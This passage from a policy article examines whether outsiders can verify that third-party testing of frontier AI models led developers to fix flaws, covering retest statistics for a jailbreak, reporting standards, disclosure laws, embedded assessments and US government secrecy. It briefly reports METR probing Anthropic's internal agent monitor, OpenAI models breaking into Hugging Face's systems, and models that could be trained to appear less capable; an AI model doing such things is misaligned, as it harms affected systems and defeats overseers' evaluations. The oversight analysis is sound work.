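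A developer can give testers more time by releasing the model to some customers first. CAISI, for example, continued testing GPT-5.6 during its limited preview. In such a preview, testers can examine a nearly finished model and the developer can still fix it before the public release, but those customers are already using it.

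## Can an outsider verify that testing caused a change?

Even a tester with a month of access may be unable to show that its work changed anything. To verify that testing caused a change, outsiders need evidence that a finding led the developer to make the change and that the change made the released model safer. They have usually had to take the developer's word for at least one of these claims.

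### Five obstacles

The developer usually writes the account of what testing changed. In its system card, it chooses which findings to mention and how to describe its response, and it often chooses the testers too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. This overlooks government institutes, though they also test mostly by agreement with the developer. Developers' accounts can also be harder to check than third parties' accounts. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to reproduce a test result. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied 0.0%.

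The developer's own staff may also have found the flaw first. Anthropic had already seen most of the problems that Apollo Research reported in Claude Opus 4, and before METR reported on o3, OpenAI had published research on models that cheat. An outside report can still matter by confirming that a flaw is real or raising its priority for repair, but the published documents seldom show whether it did. Even when a finding is new to the developer, its staff might soon have found the flaw themselves.

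Testers often work on a checkpoint that differs from the released model. If a flaw in the checkpoint is absent from the release, the developer may have fixed it because of the report, or later training may have removed it by accident. Testers also rely on the developer to tell them which version they have. A developer could publish a fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. But a tester who can reach the model only over the internet can't check the code without access to the weights.

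Testers who could correct the developer's account may not be free to do so. OpenAI requires its assessors to get approval before publishing work on unreleased models, and it had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft from METR's review of gpt-oss. That comparison was direct evidence of what had changed. The text of the June 2026 US executive order in the Federal Register likewise allows developers to require nondisclosure when they give the government early access. A tester who doesn't dispute the developer's account may therefore agree with it or may be bound by contract not to comment.

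Finally, outsiders can't see most fixes to safeguards. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a classifier blocked the answer, let alone when the developer added that protection. The developer can also change a classifier without announcing it, so a test result may soon be out of date. Independent researchers who try to repeat an attack risk losing their accounts, and they need to know the attack, which the original testers have good reason to keep secret.

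### What a checkable claim would contain

A developer could overcome much of this by publishing four facts about each important finding, preferably with the tester's confirmation.

| Fact | What to publish | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The checkpoint's name and which safeguards were on | Was the tested system close to the product? |
| Date reported | When the tester told the developer, and whether staff already knew | Did the report come before the change? |
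| Change made | What the developer changed, such as training, a classifier or access, and when | Was there a specific fix? |
| Retest of the released version | The attack's number of attempts and successes | Does the fix work for customers? |

None of these facts would show an attacker how to repeat the attack. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra meets this standard except for a retest of the public release. For Claude Opus 4, Apollo eventually retested the released model, but Anthropic never said when it had received Apollo's original report.

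### An invented example of a clean retest

Northgate, the invented company from the first section, learned in May that a jailbreak got past its safeguards in eight out of ten attempts. Suppose it retrains a classifier and launches the model. The tester then tries the jailbreak 110 times on the public version, and it fails every time.

The true success rate could be above zero even though all 110 attempts failed, but the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 2.7% on it, far below the 80% it measured in May. This bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of success. The chance of 110 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^110, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.7%.

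A success rate below that bound could still matter. If the jailbreak worked 1% of the time, the tester would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes in 110 attempts. An attacker who could try 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Northgate banned the account first. The tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

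The bound also holds only for attacks like those the tester tried. If all 110 attempts were rewordings of one jailbreak, the tester learned little about an attack that hides the request in a cipher. And if the attempts were nearly identical, they weren't really independent, so the tester learned less than 110 independent attempts would have shown.

Even a perfect retest would not show who caused the improvement. Northgate may have retrained the classifier because of the tester's report, or its own red team may have found the jailbreak in April and already started fixing it. The tester would see no successes in 110 attempts either way.

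Northgate's dated internal records could show when staff first learned of the jailbreak and why they decided to retrain the classifier. The tester could then repeat the jailbreak with the classifier switched off. If it again worked eight times in ten, that would show the classifier had been blocking it. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on GPT-5.6, with and without its safeguards, but used a jailbreak that its own automated search had found. An outsider would need Northgate's permission to see the records or switch off the classifier.

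### Reporting standards

AEF-1 recommends how long testers should have, and it also covers their access and their independence from the developer. If developers followed it, testers would be better able to contradict a misleading account. But it is a standard for the evaluation and doesn't cover what the developer does with the result.

STREAM, another standard from 2025, covers what developers report about their tests, and its first version is limited to tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It calls for details such as which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and how human experts performed on the same questions. Reporting these details would supply the first of the four facts and make a published score easier to interpret. But a developer could follow STREAM fully without disclosing that an outsider's finding had led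 to a new classifier.

Reuel and colleagues developed evaluation cards, which gather existing information about a test, its settings and the model into one record. Each card shows whether the developer or a third party reported the result, and flags cases where two reports differ. If a tester attacked a model before and after a fix, a card could show the two results side by side and whether the test settings had changed.

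The cards depend on what people have already published, which is often very little. Of the results Reuel and colleagues examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed for reproduction, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. The cards also leave decisions made during testing, including mitigations introduced partway through, to separate documents. That was a practical choice, since evaluators rarely fill in long new forms, but an outsider would need to know about those decisions to trace a change to its cause.

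All three standards are voluntary. They can make an honest account easier to check, but they can't make a developer write one.

### Disclosure laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than these standards for the companies that sign it. It requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to conduct model evaluations, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The code makes exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from the external evaluators.

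Officials at the AI Office can compare the tester's account with the developer's, so they could verify a claimed change, but the code creates no duty to tell anyone else the result. The public usually can't make this comparison, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Companies may also remove sensitive details.

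California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It does not have to report the evaluators' findings separately or say what it changed because of them. A statement that an outside organisation tested the model for two weeks might satisfy the requirement about evaluators.

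SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a developer's claim to have fixed a dangerous flaw somewhat more credible, because inventing the fix could be illegal. The law is less help in showing whether an outside tester prompted the fix, because a company that never mentions the tester has not necessarily said anything false.

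Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. An auditor with access to internal records might be able to see when a tester's report arrived and what staff did next. But because the audit concerns compliance, if a company's published procedure says only that it "considers" outside findings, an auditor could confirm that it considered one without asking whether anything changed. A yearly audit would also come after many of the launches it covers, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within seven months.

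### Embedded assessments

Evaluators in an embedded assessment usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The practice began in frontier AI in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

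An ordinary tester can't easily say that testing caused a change. Someone who sees only the model can report a flaw but can't tell whether the company's engineers were already working on it. An evaluator embedded in the company can ask the engineers and read their records.

The second assessment shows how much an outside assessment depends on the evaluators' access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither assessment tested a model before its launch.

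Both companies made broader commitments in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for METR. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower publishing rights. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can no longer veto them, as it could veto METR's reviews earlier in the year.

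OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Delays make it less difficult than redactions do to tell whether testing caused a change, because an account of what changed is still useful months after a launch.

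### The first results from METR's new access

METR published the first results from its new arrangement with Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

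METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, but they can see roughly where the gaps are. This is more informative than a report from which the company has removed the same passages without saying so. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

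On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had read the private version of the August risk report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

One difference between the two versions shows what an insider can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and added that it might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated a speed-up of about 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was not false, but nobody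 outside could have known how close the estimate was to double.

METR could use the same kind of access to find out whether a tester's report led to a fix. It would need the date the report arrived, the engineers' records and a chance to rerun the attack with the fix switched off. The November assessment was about the pace of research, so it didn't cover this.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such checks more routine. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, then report on its progress. It could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's published response to the gpt-oss reviewers resembles part of this proposal.

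The public would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the evaluator is independent, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But the company still picks the evaluators, and those who share an office with its staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they rely less on the companies they assess. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

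### CAISI's missing reports

Government testers don't depend on a developer's money, so they might be well placed to confirm what it changed. In the United States, however, they now publish less than they used to. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

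The halt is only partial. Since June, NIST has listed assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, along with guidance on running evaluations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July, even includes scores on ExploitBench. So CAISI can still publish findings on a model's capabilities, at least when the model is Chinese. Its findings on American models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, have reached the public only through the companies or anonymous sources. Attributing changes to testing requires published findings on American models, because CAISI gives American developers feedback before launch.

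Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the most capable models raise real security concerns, but argued that open findings help researchers and developers outside government. One recipient was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the Journal, he was among the officials who had ordered the pause.

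CAISI's independence has also come into question. In a story ABC News published on 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

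The arrangement makes it harder to trace a change to testing, even if nobody alters a finding. If the White House asks a company to restrict a model after seeing CAISI's results, an outsider who hasn't seen them can't tell whether officials acted because of a test, other intelligence or a political dispute. The export controls on Fable 5 have already raised that question.

### The unpublished US framework

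An official confirmed in August that the government's unpublished testing framework is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. The official added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the complete text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The administration replied in September with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out.

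The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it calls for officials to report flaws to developers, record the response or retest a repaired model.

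### How much secrecy does security require?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Attackers could use a detailed report on a jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if the fix is narrow. If the government published its cyber benchmarks, developers could train models to do well on them or to appear less capable than they are. Foreign governments could also learn which attacks American officials worry about most. Developers might share less if they expected competitors to read about their unreleased models, so testers would learn less about the risks.

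These reasons apply strongly to attack methods, test questions and details of how a developer trains its models, but much less to the four facts in a checkable claim. CAISI could publish that it reported a serious flaw in a named version on a given date, and that the flaw was gone when it tested the public release. It wouldn't have to describe the flaw. UK AISI already publishes the success rates and costs of simulated attacks by OpenAI's models while leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. If a developer hasn't finished a repair, the institute can wait to publish until it has.

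The case for keeping the framework's procedures secret is even weaker, because the administration has not classified them. Explaining who tests a model, when they report and whether they check the fix would give an attacker little help. Parts of the text might reveal a threshold or a company's secrets, but the government could redact those parts and release the rest.

Jake Taylor, who established the US centre, calls for standardised tools that anyone can use to check a model against open safety benchmarks (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Outsiders could then retest a released model without waiting for CAISI or the developer to publish results. But developers could train their models to pass a public test, so government testers would still need some private ones.
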